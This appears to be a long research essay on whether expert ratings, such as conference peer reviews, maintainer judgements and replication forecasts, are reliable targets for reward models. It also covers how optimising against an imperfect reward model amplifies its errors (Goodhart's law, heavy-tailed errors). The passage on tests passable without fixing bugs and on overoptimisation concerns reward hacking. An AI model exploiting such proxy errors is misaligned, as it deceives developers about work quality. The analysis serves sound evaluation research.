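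### How much of a score is one person's opinion

Cortes and Lawrence traced the split decisions to the scores. They treated each score as a sum:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. The shared view had a variance of 1.28, leniency 0.24 and individual opinion 1.27. So after correcting for lenient and harsh reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinion that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

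The true share of individual opinion may be higher. Each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, and averaging three scores cancels some of the individual opinion. With these variances, the two committees' averages should have had a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their estimate, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviews. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviews would mean that the shared part was a little under 30% of the variation. Their simulation also predicted that the committees would agree on about 63% of accepted papers. They agreed on half, although the sample was small enough that chance could explain the difference.

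The shared part, which they call the paper's objective quality, is only what the reviewers have in common, including any mistake they all make.

More recent reviews show even less agreement. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) study first-round scores at another large machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In their model of the ratings, the correlation between two independent readings of the same paper was 0.27 for the 2023 conference and 0.19 for the 2027 one, which received its first reviews in autumn 2026. When they simulated the 2027 conference twice with different reviewers, only 47% of the papers accepted in one simulation were also accepted in the other, compared with 32% under random selection.

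The agreement figure seems to have fallen because papers' ratings became more alike, not because reviewers became careless as the number of reviewed papers grew from about 4,800 to 40,000. Up to 2025, the last year with the same rating scale, reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less than before. But fewer papers got clearly high ratings and more were rated near the acceptance line, so the variance between papers fell by a third. Equally careful reviewers will have a lower agreement figure for a set of similar papers than for a set with obvious winners. The figure therefore depends on the papers as well as the reviewers, and it is risky to apply it to a different collection of work.

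### From 61% agreement to accuracy

Reward models mostly learn from pairs, so the most useful figure for comparison is how often two reviewers prefer the same item in a pair. Bao and colleagues calculated this from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences held between 2017 and 2025, in fields from computer science to medicine. They paired papers from the same conference and checked whether the reviewers listed in one position, such as Reviewer 1, preferred the same paper as those in another, such as Reviewer 2. Over 1,000 random choices of positions, the two sets of reviewers agreed an average of 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

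The 61% agreement fits the other evidence fairly well. If two reviewers' scores are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the reviewers will prefer the same paper in a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. Agreement of 61% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, close to the 0.33 that Arbuzov and colleagues found between reviewers' final ratings of papers at ICLR 2025. Their estimate of 0.19 for the first round of ICLR 2027 would mean agreement of only 56%.

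To get from agreement to accuracy, suppose that one paper in each pair really is better. Each reviewer picks it with probability p, and one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two reviewers judge independently and each is right with probability p, then 61% agreement means p is about 0.73. In 100 pairs, both reviewers would be right about 54 times and both wrong about 7 times, and they would disagree on the other 39.

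A model that always picked the better paper would match one of these reviewers only 73% of the time, because the reviewer is wrong in the remaining 27% of pairs. More generally, a model that is right with probability q matches a reviewer with probability

match = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If the model matches reviewers 67% of the time, q is 0.86, meaning it would be right in 86% of pairs, more often than the reviewers whose choices it learned from. This can happen because when reviewers make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings, and the model learns what the reviewers have in common. A model that matched reviewers 61% of the time would be exactly as accurate as one reviewer. So if the assumptions hold, a model that matches reviewers more often than they match each other is more accurate than a reviewer.

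### When reviewers make the same mistake

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is hard to believe. Reviewers in a field have similar training and read the same papers, and they may all be too impressed by a fashionable method or a confident style.

Suppose that in 20% of pairs something makes the worse paper more attractive to every reviewer. In all pairs, each reviewer picks the more attractive paper with probability 0.73, as before. Two reviewers will still agree 61% of the time, because their agreement depends on how strongly they are drawn to a paper and not on whether it deserves it. Everything else changes:

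| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared bias in 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers agree | 61% | 61% |
| One reviewer is right | 73% | 64% |
| The majority of nine reviewers is right | 94% | 76% |
| A model that matches reviewers 67% of the time is right | 86% | 72% |
| A model that always picks the reviewers' favourite is right | 100% | 80% |
| A perfect judge matches a reviewer | 73% | 64% |

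The 72% assumes that the model departs from the reviewers' favourite equally often whether or not the favourite is the better paper.

A majority vote of nine such reviewers is right 76% of the time, and no panel of them, however large, could exceed 80%. More training data can't take a reward model past 80% either.

Worse, a developer who chose between models by how often they agreed with reviewers would now reject a perfect judge. The perfect judge would match a reviewer 64% of the time, while a model that always picked the reviewers' favourite would match 73% of the time.

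We can't tell from the reviewers' choices which column of the table applies. Without assumptions about how their mistakes are related, the 61% figure proves very little. When two reviewers disagree, one is right and the other is wrong, so disagreement in 39% of pairs means that reviewers are, on average, right at least 19.5% of the time and wrong at least 19.5% of the time. When they agree, both could be right or both could be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere between 19.5% and 80.5%.

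Agreement between reviewers is evidence of *reliability* (a measurement gives the same result when repeated), but it does not establish *validity* (the measurement measures the right thing). Cortes and Lawrence write that "Consistency does not imply correctness", and give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree almost perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. Cortes and Lawrence add that if a conference is going to make mistakes anyway, some variation may be good, because it stops one kind of paper from losing out every time. A single reward model removes that variation, so an unusual idea that one reviewer in four would have defended may lose every comparison.

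Agreement can rise while decisions get worse. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper was 0.15 before authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers, and 0.33 afterwards. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their scores as real reviewers had, but without learning anything new about the papers. In the simulation, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Reviewers mostly raised low scores towards their colleagues' higher ones, which discarded some justified criticism along with the unjustified.

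Real discussions can also correct misunderstandings, and the scores don't show how often they do. But the NeurIPS experiment suggests that discussion does little to bring separate groups' scores closer. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. A developer who has experts discuss their ratings before submitting them should keep the original ratings too, because the later agreement may be partly politeness.

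### AI reviewers that agree with themselves

An AI model can review the same paper many times with no memory of its earlier reviews, so researchers can measure how often its reviews agree. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a study that Zongrui Yang's team at the University of Auckland published in October 2026. The team had several models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

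Voss treats this as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, which seems too harsh. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding test. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would pass it for only about 57% of papers. With every model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for at least 91.5% of the papers. Two human reviewers of the same paper rarely agree that closely.

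In other tests, some models scored the same paper much more consistently than others. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had six models review ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) had six AI reviewers rate 150 ICLR submissions twice. The two ratings differed for 5% of papers with Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, and for 6% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it gave a rating without writing a review. For the other models and settings, they differed for 10% to 38%.

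These reviewers agreed with themselves much more than with each other. On the same papers, Jev's average rating was 8.43 out of 10 and Claude Haiku 5.5's was 3.95. Jev rated 99% of the papers at least a weak accept, while Haiku rated 7% that highly. The reviewers also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. At most one of these reviewers can be right about how many papers deserve acceptance, even if each gives consistent ratings.

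A judge can also be consistent because it barely distinguishes between the things it judges. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, had two AI judges each grade every submission four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's four verdicts always agreed on whether a submission passed the first two requirements, because it never judged that one did.

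The consistency may not last when the model is updated, either. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared versions of the same AI reviewer on ICLR 2027 submissions. When Guo ran Claude Opus 4.6 a second time on about two dozen papers, one verdict changed between accept and reject. The same was true of Opus 5.5, released seven months later. But on 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%, and Opus 5.5 accepted none of the papers that Opus 4.6 had rejected. The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers, so most of the change was in the threshold for acceptance. A developer who uses an AI judge's pass mark in training would have to reset it for every new version.

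Averaging several ratings doesn't help with this sort of error. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old model, rate 230 papers five times from their abstracts. It then measured the model's agreement with the true verdicts using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a pass mark of 6, kappa was about 0.05 both for one rating and for the average of five. Averaging reduced the random variation, but the model still rated too many weak papers above the pass mark. Moving the pass mark so that the model rejected the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.29 with a single rating. That correction required information from outside the model about how many papers people had rejected.

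A panel of different AI models is a more promising remedy, since their mistakes might differ. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a test by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two and a half to three human reviewers would, but even all eight reviews together left out between a third and a half of the weaknesses human reviewers had identified. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer to each other but not to the human ratings.

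Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human reviews. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conference based its decisions on them. But the 11.2% shows that nine models can agree with one another and still disagree with people. If the people were right, a developer who treated nine matching votes as strong evidence would have been misled.

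### Does a reward model exceed reviewer agreement?

Bao and colleagues say that their reward models exceed inter-reviewer agreement, which was 61%. The models trained only on biology or only on social science did so on every question, but those for chemistry and medicine fell short on some. The models' scores and the reviewers' agreement also come from different tests, which weakens the comparison even where a model scored higher.

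The reviewers judged finished papers at conferences, whereas the model judged short hypotheses based on preprints. Since agreement depends on how different the items are, reviewers' agreement about papers is a poor guide to scientists' agreement about hypotheses. The survey can't be used to measure scientists' agreement either, because nobody in it rated another scientist's set of hypotheses.

Another difference is that each scientist in the survey rated both hypotheses in a pair. In the conference data, Reviewer 1 of one paper is usually not the same person as Reviewer 1 of another, so a paper can "win" because it drew a lenient reviewer. A rough calculation from the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated, assuming a bell curve, gives 66.7% agreement if two reviewers each scored both papers and 65.2% if four different reviewers gave the four scores. That gap of 1.5 percentage points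 is small, but it is larger than the one point by which the feasibility models beat the 61% benchmark in biology and social science.

The reward model also had the scientist's own hypotheses as input, which provided some evidence of that person's taste. A second conference reviewer has no such evidence about the first reviewer's taste.

Ties can change the result by more than any of this. Bao and colleagues removed ties when they tested the model on novelty, leaving only pairs where the scientist had a preference. Conference reviewers often tie because their scales are coarse. In the distribution of ratings that Guo gives for ICLR 2027, two ratings drawn at random are the same about 42% of the time. Suppose two reviewers agree on 65% of the pairs in which both have a preference, and a quarter of all pairs involve a tie. If a researcher breaks the ties by coin toss, agreement drops to 61%.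 A reward model that matched reviewers 65% of the time with ties removed would then appear to do better than the reviewers, when the only difference is how ties were handled.

One difference probably puts the model at a disadvantage. It was tested on pairs that were adjacent in a scientist's ranking, such as the second and third choices, and not on easier pairs such as the first and fifth, whereas random pairs of conference papers include many that are far apart. So the comparison could be unfair in either direction, by an unknown amount.

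If two scientists agreed on 75% of these hypothesis pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, each would be right 85% of the time. A model that matched them 67% of the time would be right only 74% of the time, so the same score that looked better than a reviewer's would be clearly worse than a scientist's.

Bao and colleagues are more careful in the details than in the headline claim. They call the 61% figure an "interpretive baseline" and say their models align only moderately with experts and encode current taste, so developers will have to update them as fields change. They also argue that closing the remaining gap is not the goal, because scientists keep revising their standards for judging ideas. A model that perfectly predicted today's preferences would not contribute to that revision.

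In a fair comparison, several experts would rate the same hypotheses. The researcher would hold back one expert's ratings, then check how often that expert and the model each match the others on the same pairs, counting ties the same way for both. If the model has information about a rater's taste, the researcher should also report the model's accuracy without it.

Guo's test of AI reviewers comes close to this design, though the AI reviewers were prompted judges, not trained reward models. For 99 ICLR 2027 submissions with three human reviews each, Guo held back one reviewer and used the average of the other two as the reference. The held-back reviewer's ratings correlated with the reference at 0.23, and Claude Opus 5.5's at 0.44. When Guo rounded the model's finer scores to the four levels that people had used, so that both had the same chance of ties, the model's advantage was 0.22, with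 a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. Opus 5.5 probably predicts other reviewers' ratings better than a typical reviewer does, but the advantage could be anything from trivial to very large.

Human raters can do better than a model when they are more careful. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset of philosophical critiques, human colleagues came closer to the main rater's scores than GPT-5 did on the same critiques. A model can more easily beat a reviewer when the reviewers are hurried and the papers are hard to tell apart. Even a fair test only measures who best predicts the other reviewers, so a model can win by learning a bias that those reviewers share.

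## Checking expert ratings against later outcomes

To find a bias that all the experts share, developers need evidence that doesn't come from the experts' first impressions. They can wait for later outcomes, or pay someone to carry out the ideas, and then see whether the highly rated ones turned out better. These checks are slow and expensive, so few people run them. The available outcomes are also imperfect measures of an idea's quality, and each has different errors.

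### Carrying out the ideas

The most direct check is to carry out ideas that experts have already rated. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas from their earlier study, all of which were about new ways to prompt language models. Experts had written some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the rest. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had preferred the AI's.

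Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from the topics that researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI, and the researchers didn't know which they had. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. The table shows average scores out of 10.

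| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more on each one and ended up lower. When each idea is counted once, the human ideas' final lead is small enough that it could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it is only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

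The first reviewers overestimated the effectiveness of AI ideas by 1.9 points and that of human ideas by only about 0.05. A reward model trained on their ratings would have learned to score the AI ideas higher. If the reviewers had overrated every idea by the same amount, a reward model trained on pairs of ideas would have been unaffected, because it learns only from the differences between ratings.

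A policy in training produces only AI ideas, so it matters even more whether the first ratings could pick out the better ones among those. Si and colleagues report the correlation between each idea's scores before and after:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

With 24 ideas, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.4 in either direction, so none of these figures is clearly different from zero. For the AI ideas' overall score, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. The first ratings may have contained some information about which AI ideas would turn out well, but probably not much.

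The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned before.

Some AI ideas also called for human evaluations that were too expensive to run. One proposed recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about this. Researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation in six AI ideas and in none of the human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI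 ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

The final scores are still opinions, and the later reviewers came from a similar group and used a similar form. A bias that survives seeing the results, such as a preference for fashionable topics, would therefore affect both sets of scores. The effectiveness score is probably the most trustworthy, because reviewers had to judge whether the method had beaten established alternatives in the experiments. The researchers with AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other researchers, although reviewers rated the code equally good.

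The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and later models may not have the same weaknesses. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts compared proposals from newer models with papers published in 2026, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. So experts don't always overrate AI ideas on first reading. But published papers are harder to match than ideas that researchers wrote for a study, and nobody carried out the AI proposals to see whether the experts were right.

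### Review scores and citations

Citations are much easier to collect as an outcome, since they accumulate without anyone running an experiment. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero. They also traced where the rejected papers had eventually appeared, and for those the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

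This conclusion may be slightly overstated. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepted the top-scoring quarter, a relationship that produces a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would produce one of about 0.15 among the accepted ones. Lawrence's *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* reports 414 accepted papers, which puts the 95% confidence interval for their correlation at roughly −0.05 to 0.15. The scores may therefore have been almost as informative about good papers as about poor ones. They weren't very informative about either, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only 5% of the variation.

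Answers to two other questions on the review form correlated with citations at least as strongly as the main score did. The correlation was 0.16 for reviewers' ratings of a paper's likely impact and 0.25 for their confidence in their own reviews. Perhaps reviewers are more confident about papers on popular subjects, which also get more citations.

Citations are themselves a measure of approval, so a weak correlation with them doesn't prove that the scores were bad. Researchers may cite a paper because it was right, but also because it was famous, supplied a useful dataset or made an error worth correcting. The people who cite papers also belong to the same community as the people who review them and follow the same fashions, so both groups may approve of work based on a mistaken theory. Physicists in 1880, for example, would have cited a good paper on the aether, which physicists later abandoned.

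Citations also depend partly on other reviewers' decisions. A rejected paper gets more readers if a well-known journal or conference later accepts it, so some of the 0.22 could reflect only agreement between the two groups of reviewers. Citations are still somewhat useful as a check because they come from many more people than the three or four who reviewed the paper, and some of those people have tried to build on the work. But a reward model that predicts citations well may have learned only what is popular.

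### Predicting results before anyone knows them

Developers can avoid most of these problems by asking experts to predict something that an experiment will settle. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) asked which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. In the SCORE programme, people and AI systems predicted which published social-science findings would replicate, meaning that another team would find the same thing in new data (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

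| Prediction | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI research ideas won | 49% (majority of five) | 64% (trained on past results) |
| Results in physics, chemistry and biology | about 20% | 14% to 26% |
| Whether social-science findings replicate | 68% and 73% (two methods) | couldn't tell which would (trained to predict experts' judgements) |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows. Random guessing would get about half the answers right in the first and last rows, but many *SciPredict* questions ask for a number or a written answer.

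Wen and colleagues had five experts judge each of 45 pairs of ideas, which they describe as a challenging subset of their test. The experts read descriptions with the results removed and took about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote did no better than a coin toss. Each expert matched the majority 75.1% of the time, but this overstates their agreement because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

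We can use these figures to test whether experts' mistakes are unrelated. If experts favoured one idea equally strongly in every pair, the 75.1% implies that two of them would agree about 59% of the time, close to the 61% for conference reviewers. If their mistakes were also unrelated, each expert would be right about 71% of the time and the majority of five about 85%. The majority was actually right on only 22 of the 45 pairs (49%), and the upper end of the confidence interval is only about 63%. The most likely explanation is that the experts shared many of their mistakes. For example, Wen and colleagues report that when the more mathematical of two ideas failed, the experts had often favoured it.

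The model in the first row is a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, whose winners were known from results rather than opinions, and combined with a tool for finding related papers. It got only seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did. But on the full test of 1,585 pairs it scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without this training scored about 51%, so the training made a large difference.

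Wen and colleagues then tested the model on 33 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, pairing each with an existing method. The model correctly predicted which would do better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. With so few ideas, its true accuracy could be from about 47% to 78%. Many new ideas fail, so always predicting that the existing method would win might have been just as accurate.

In *SciPredict*, the experts were no more accurate than the models overall, but they could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they thought the question was. Developers could ask raters how predictable each outcome is and give more weight to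 their ratings of outcomes they consider more predictable.

*SciPredict* tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer models can usefully predict the results of at least some machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to a program would affect its score on a set task. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the real results. That share was 94% for classifying toxic comments and 39% for identifying dog breeds.

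No human experts took part, so the study can't show how they would compare. Predicting whether a change would improve or worsen the score was also easier than in real research, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make it worse. Nearly all of a researcher's ideas are meant to help, and it is hard to tell which ones will.

The replication forecasts are the closest analogue to a reward model of expert judgement. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* tested two groups of forecasters, one using a betting market and the other structured discussion, on 37 replications. In pairs where only one finding replicated, each group rated that finding higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

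Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, built three AI systems to predict those experts' judgements. The systems matched the general spread of the judgements moderately well but couldn't distinguish the findings that replicated from those that didn't. Presumably they had learned what experts' ratings tend to look like, but not what allowed the experts to be right.

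Training on outcomes worked better, though not reliably. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a contest in which teams received the outcomes of past replications and predicted new ones. None of the ten teams in the first round did better than giving every finding a 50% chance, but all fifteen in the second round did. Of the findings their models rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth.

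The third round used findings from health research, and only eight of the fifteen teams beat the 50% guess. Models trained on the earlier results may have predicted too many successes, because only 46% of these findings replicated, down from 55% in the round before. Even a model trained on outcomes needs to be checked again when it is used in a new field.

### When experts are stricter than the test

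An automatic test covers only what its writer thought to check, so it isn't necessarily the best outcome to compare expert ratings against, even though its result doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. In programming, experts who read the finished work often find problems that the test misses.

Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge proposed changes into the software. The popular benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real problems from such projects and runs tests on their solutions. The AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

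That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke another part of the program or didn't fix the problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks (2025)* shows how a change can pass a test without fixing the problem. The charting library seaborn mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to pairs of numbers. The test covered only pairs with both numbers missing, so a change could pass without handling pairs with only one missing.

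Here expert approval is the stricter signal and, for most purposes, the better one. The maintainers know the rest of the program and will have to maintain the change. They can also inspect the finished work, whereas Si and colleagues' first reviewers had to imagine how an idea would turn out. Expert ratings are probably more reliable when experts can inspect the work itself than when they have to predict how it will turn out.

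Developers should still be careful about training on maintainers' everyday decisions. METR's maintainers didn't know who had written the code, but most maintainers have some idea. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests (2026)* found that some reject changes because they oppose AI code on principle, or because a change looks AI-written. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged? (2026)*, which covers 8,106 fixes by AI agents, found that some weren't merged because of timing or workflow. A reward model trained on these decisions would learn to reward code for not looking AI-written as well as for being good.

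Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write tests for one particular solution, which may fail other solutions that work. When METR's maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. It makes sense to collect both test results and expert ratings, and to have someone look closely at the cases where they disagree.

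### Setting aside a sample with known outcomes

Developers should choose their outcome check before training starts. If they choose it later, they will be tempted to pick whichever outcome makes the reward model look good.

1. **Define success in writing.** For an experiment plan, this might be a result that clearly supports or rules out the hypothesis. *rTaste (2026)* had AI agents register a threshold for each experiment they proposed and forecast whether the result would meet it, all before any experiment ran. It is best to use two outcomes with different weaknesses, such as a benchmark result and a blind review of the finished work.

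2. **Collect items at random, including weak ones.** A sample of only highly rated ideas would have the same problem as the accepted NeurIPS papers. Some of the items should be AI-written, since experts may misjudge those differently. Existing results are the cheapest source. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation (2026)* took 11,488 pairs of ideas with measured winners from public leaderboards. But published ideas have mostly worked at least once, so developers should also carry out some new ones.

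3. **Split by date.** The results in the sample should be newer than anything in the reward model's training data, including the data behind the language model it started from. Otherwise the model may simply remember who won. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off.

4. **Have experts rate the sample without knowing the outcomes.** They should use the same form and take the same time as for the training ratings. Anyone who recognises an item should skip it.

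5. **Lock the sample away.** Nobody should use it to train the reward model, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. Each look at the results makes it easier to tune the model to this particular sample.

6. **Make three comparisons.** Check how often the reward model matches the experts, how often the experts match the outcomes, and how often the reward model matches the outcomes. Report human-written and AI-written items separately.

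The sample has to be fairly large. With 45 independent pairs, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 15 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out two new ideas for each of 400 pairs would take more than 80,000 hours. Most developers will have to rely on existing results and on experiments that a computer can run quickly, and use slower ones only for a small extra check.

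Suppose a reward model matches the experts on 70% of 400 pairs, but the experts match the outcomes on only 52%. The main problem is then the judgement gap, which more of the same ratings won't narrow. If the experts instead match the outcomes on 75% of pairs, but the reward model matches the experts on only 55%, the main problem is the prediction gap, and the developer should work on the model.

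## How optimisation pulls the score away from what it measures

A reward model can do well on a held-out sample and still fail when it is used to train an AI system. The sample contains ordinary work, but training favours whatever scores highest. Work gets a very high score partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it, so training for high scores also reinforces the reward model's mistakes.

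This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer has to train on some measure, so it helps to know how much damage to expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the measure as the true value plus an error and shows that the damage depends mainly on how often the error is very large.

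### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 experiment plans for the same proposal, and a developer keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Each plan's score is

proxy = true value + error

The true value and the error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan has a proxy score of about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6, but a true value of only about 2.3.

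Gao and colleagues prove the general rule. With normal errors and means of zero,

expected true value = proxy × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

Here both variances are 1, so half of any high score is error. If the error's standard deviation were 0.5, the true value would make up 80% of the score.

The winning plan is still better than about 99% of what the policy writes, but the reward model is much worse at telling the leading plans apart than at comparing plans in general. Across all plans, its scores correlate at 0.71 with the true values, and it picks the better of two random plans 75% of the time. Among the top 1% by score, the correlation is about 0.30 and the pairwise accuracy about 59%. The leading plans have similar scores, so their order depends mostly on the reward model's errors. A developer who measured 75% on ordinary plans would overestimate its accuracy on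 the comparisons that matter most in training.

With normal errors, harder selection keeps raising the true value of the chosen plan, but by less and less. The top-scoring plan out of a million would have a true value of about 3.4. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the "benign" case. As selection gets harder, the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring items shrinks towards zero, but their true value continues to rise.

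### When a few errors are enormous

A reward model's errors may not be normally distributed. The model could be accurate on almost every plan and wildly wrong about a few, perhaps because they contain a phrase that happened to appear in many top-rated training examples. A distribution is called *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than they would under any exponential curve. A normally distributed error exceeds six standard deviations about once in a billion draws, compared with about once in a thousand for the heavy-tailed errors in the table below.

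The table shows the average true value of the winning plan. The heavy-tailed errors come from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that their standard deviation is also 1.

| Plans to choose from | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the plan with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 is worse than the top scorer out of 10, and the top scorer out of a million is hardly better than a plan picked at random. The developer would see nothing wrong, because the winner of 1,000 has an average proxy score of about 8.3, compared with 4.6 under normal errors. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the correlation on ordinary plans either, since it is 0.71 in both cases.

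With normal errors, a score as high as 8 most likely comes from both a fairly high true value and a fairly large error, but with heavy-tailed errors it most likely comes from one enormous error, which can happen to a plan of any quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if independent errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, harder and harder selection brings the expected true value back to the average.

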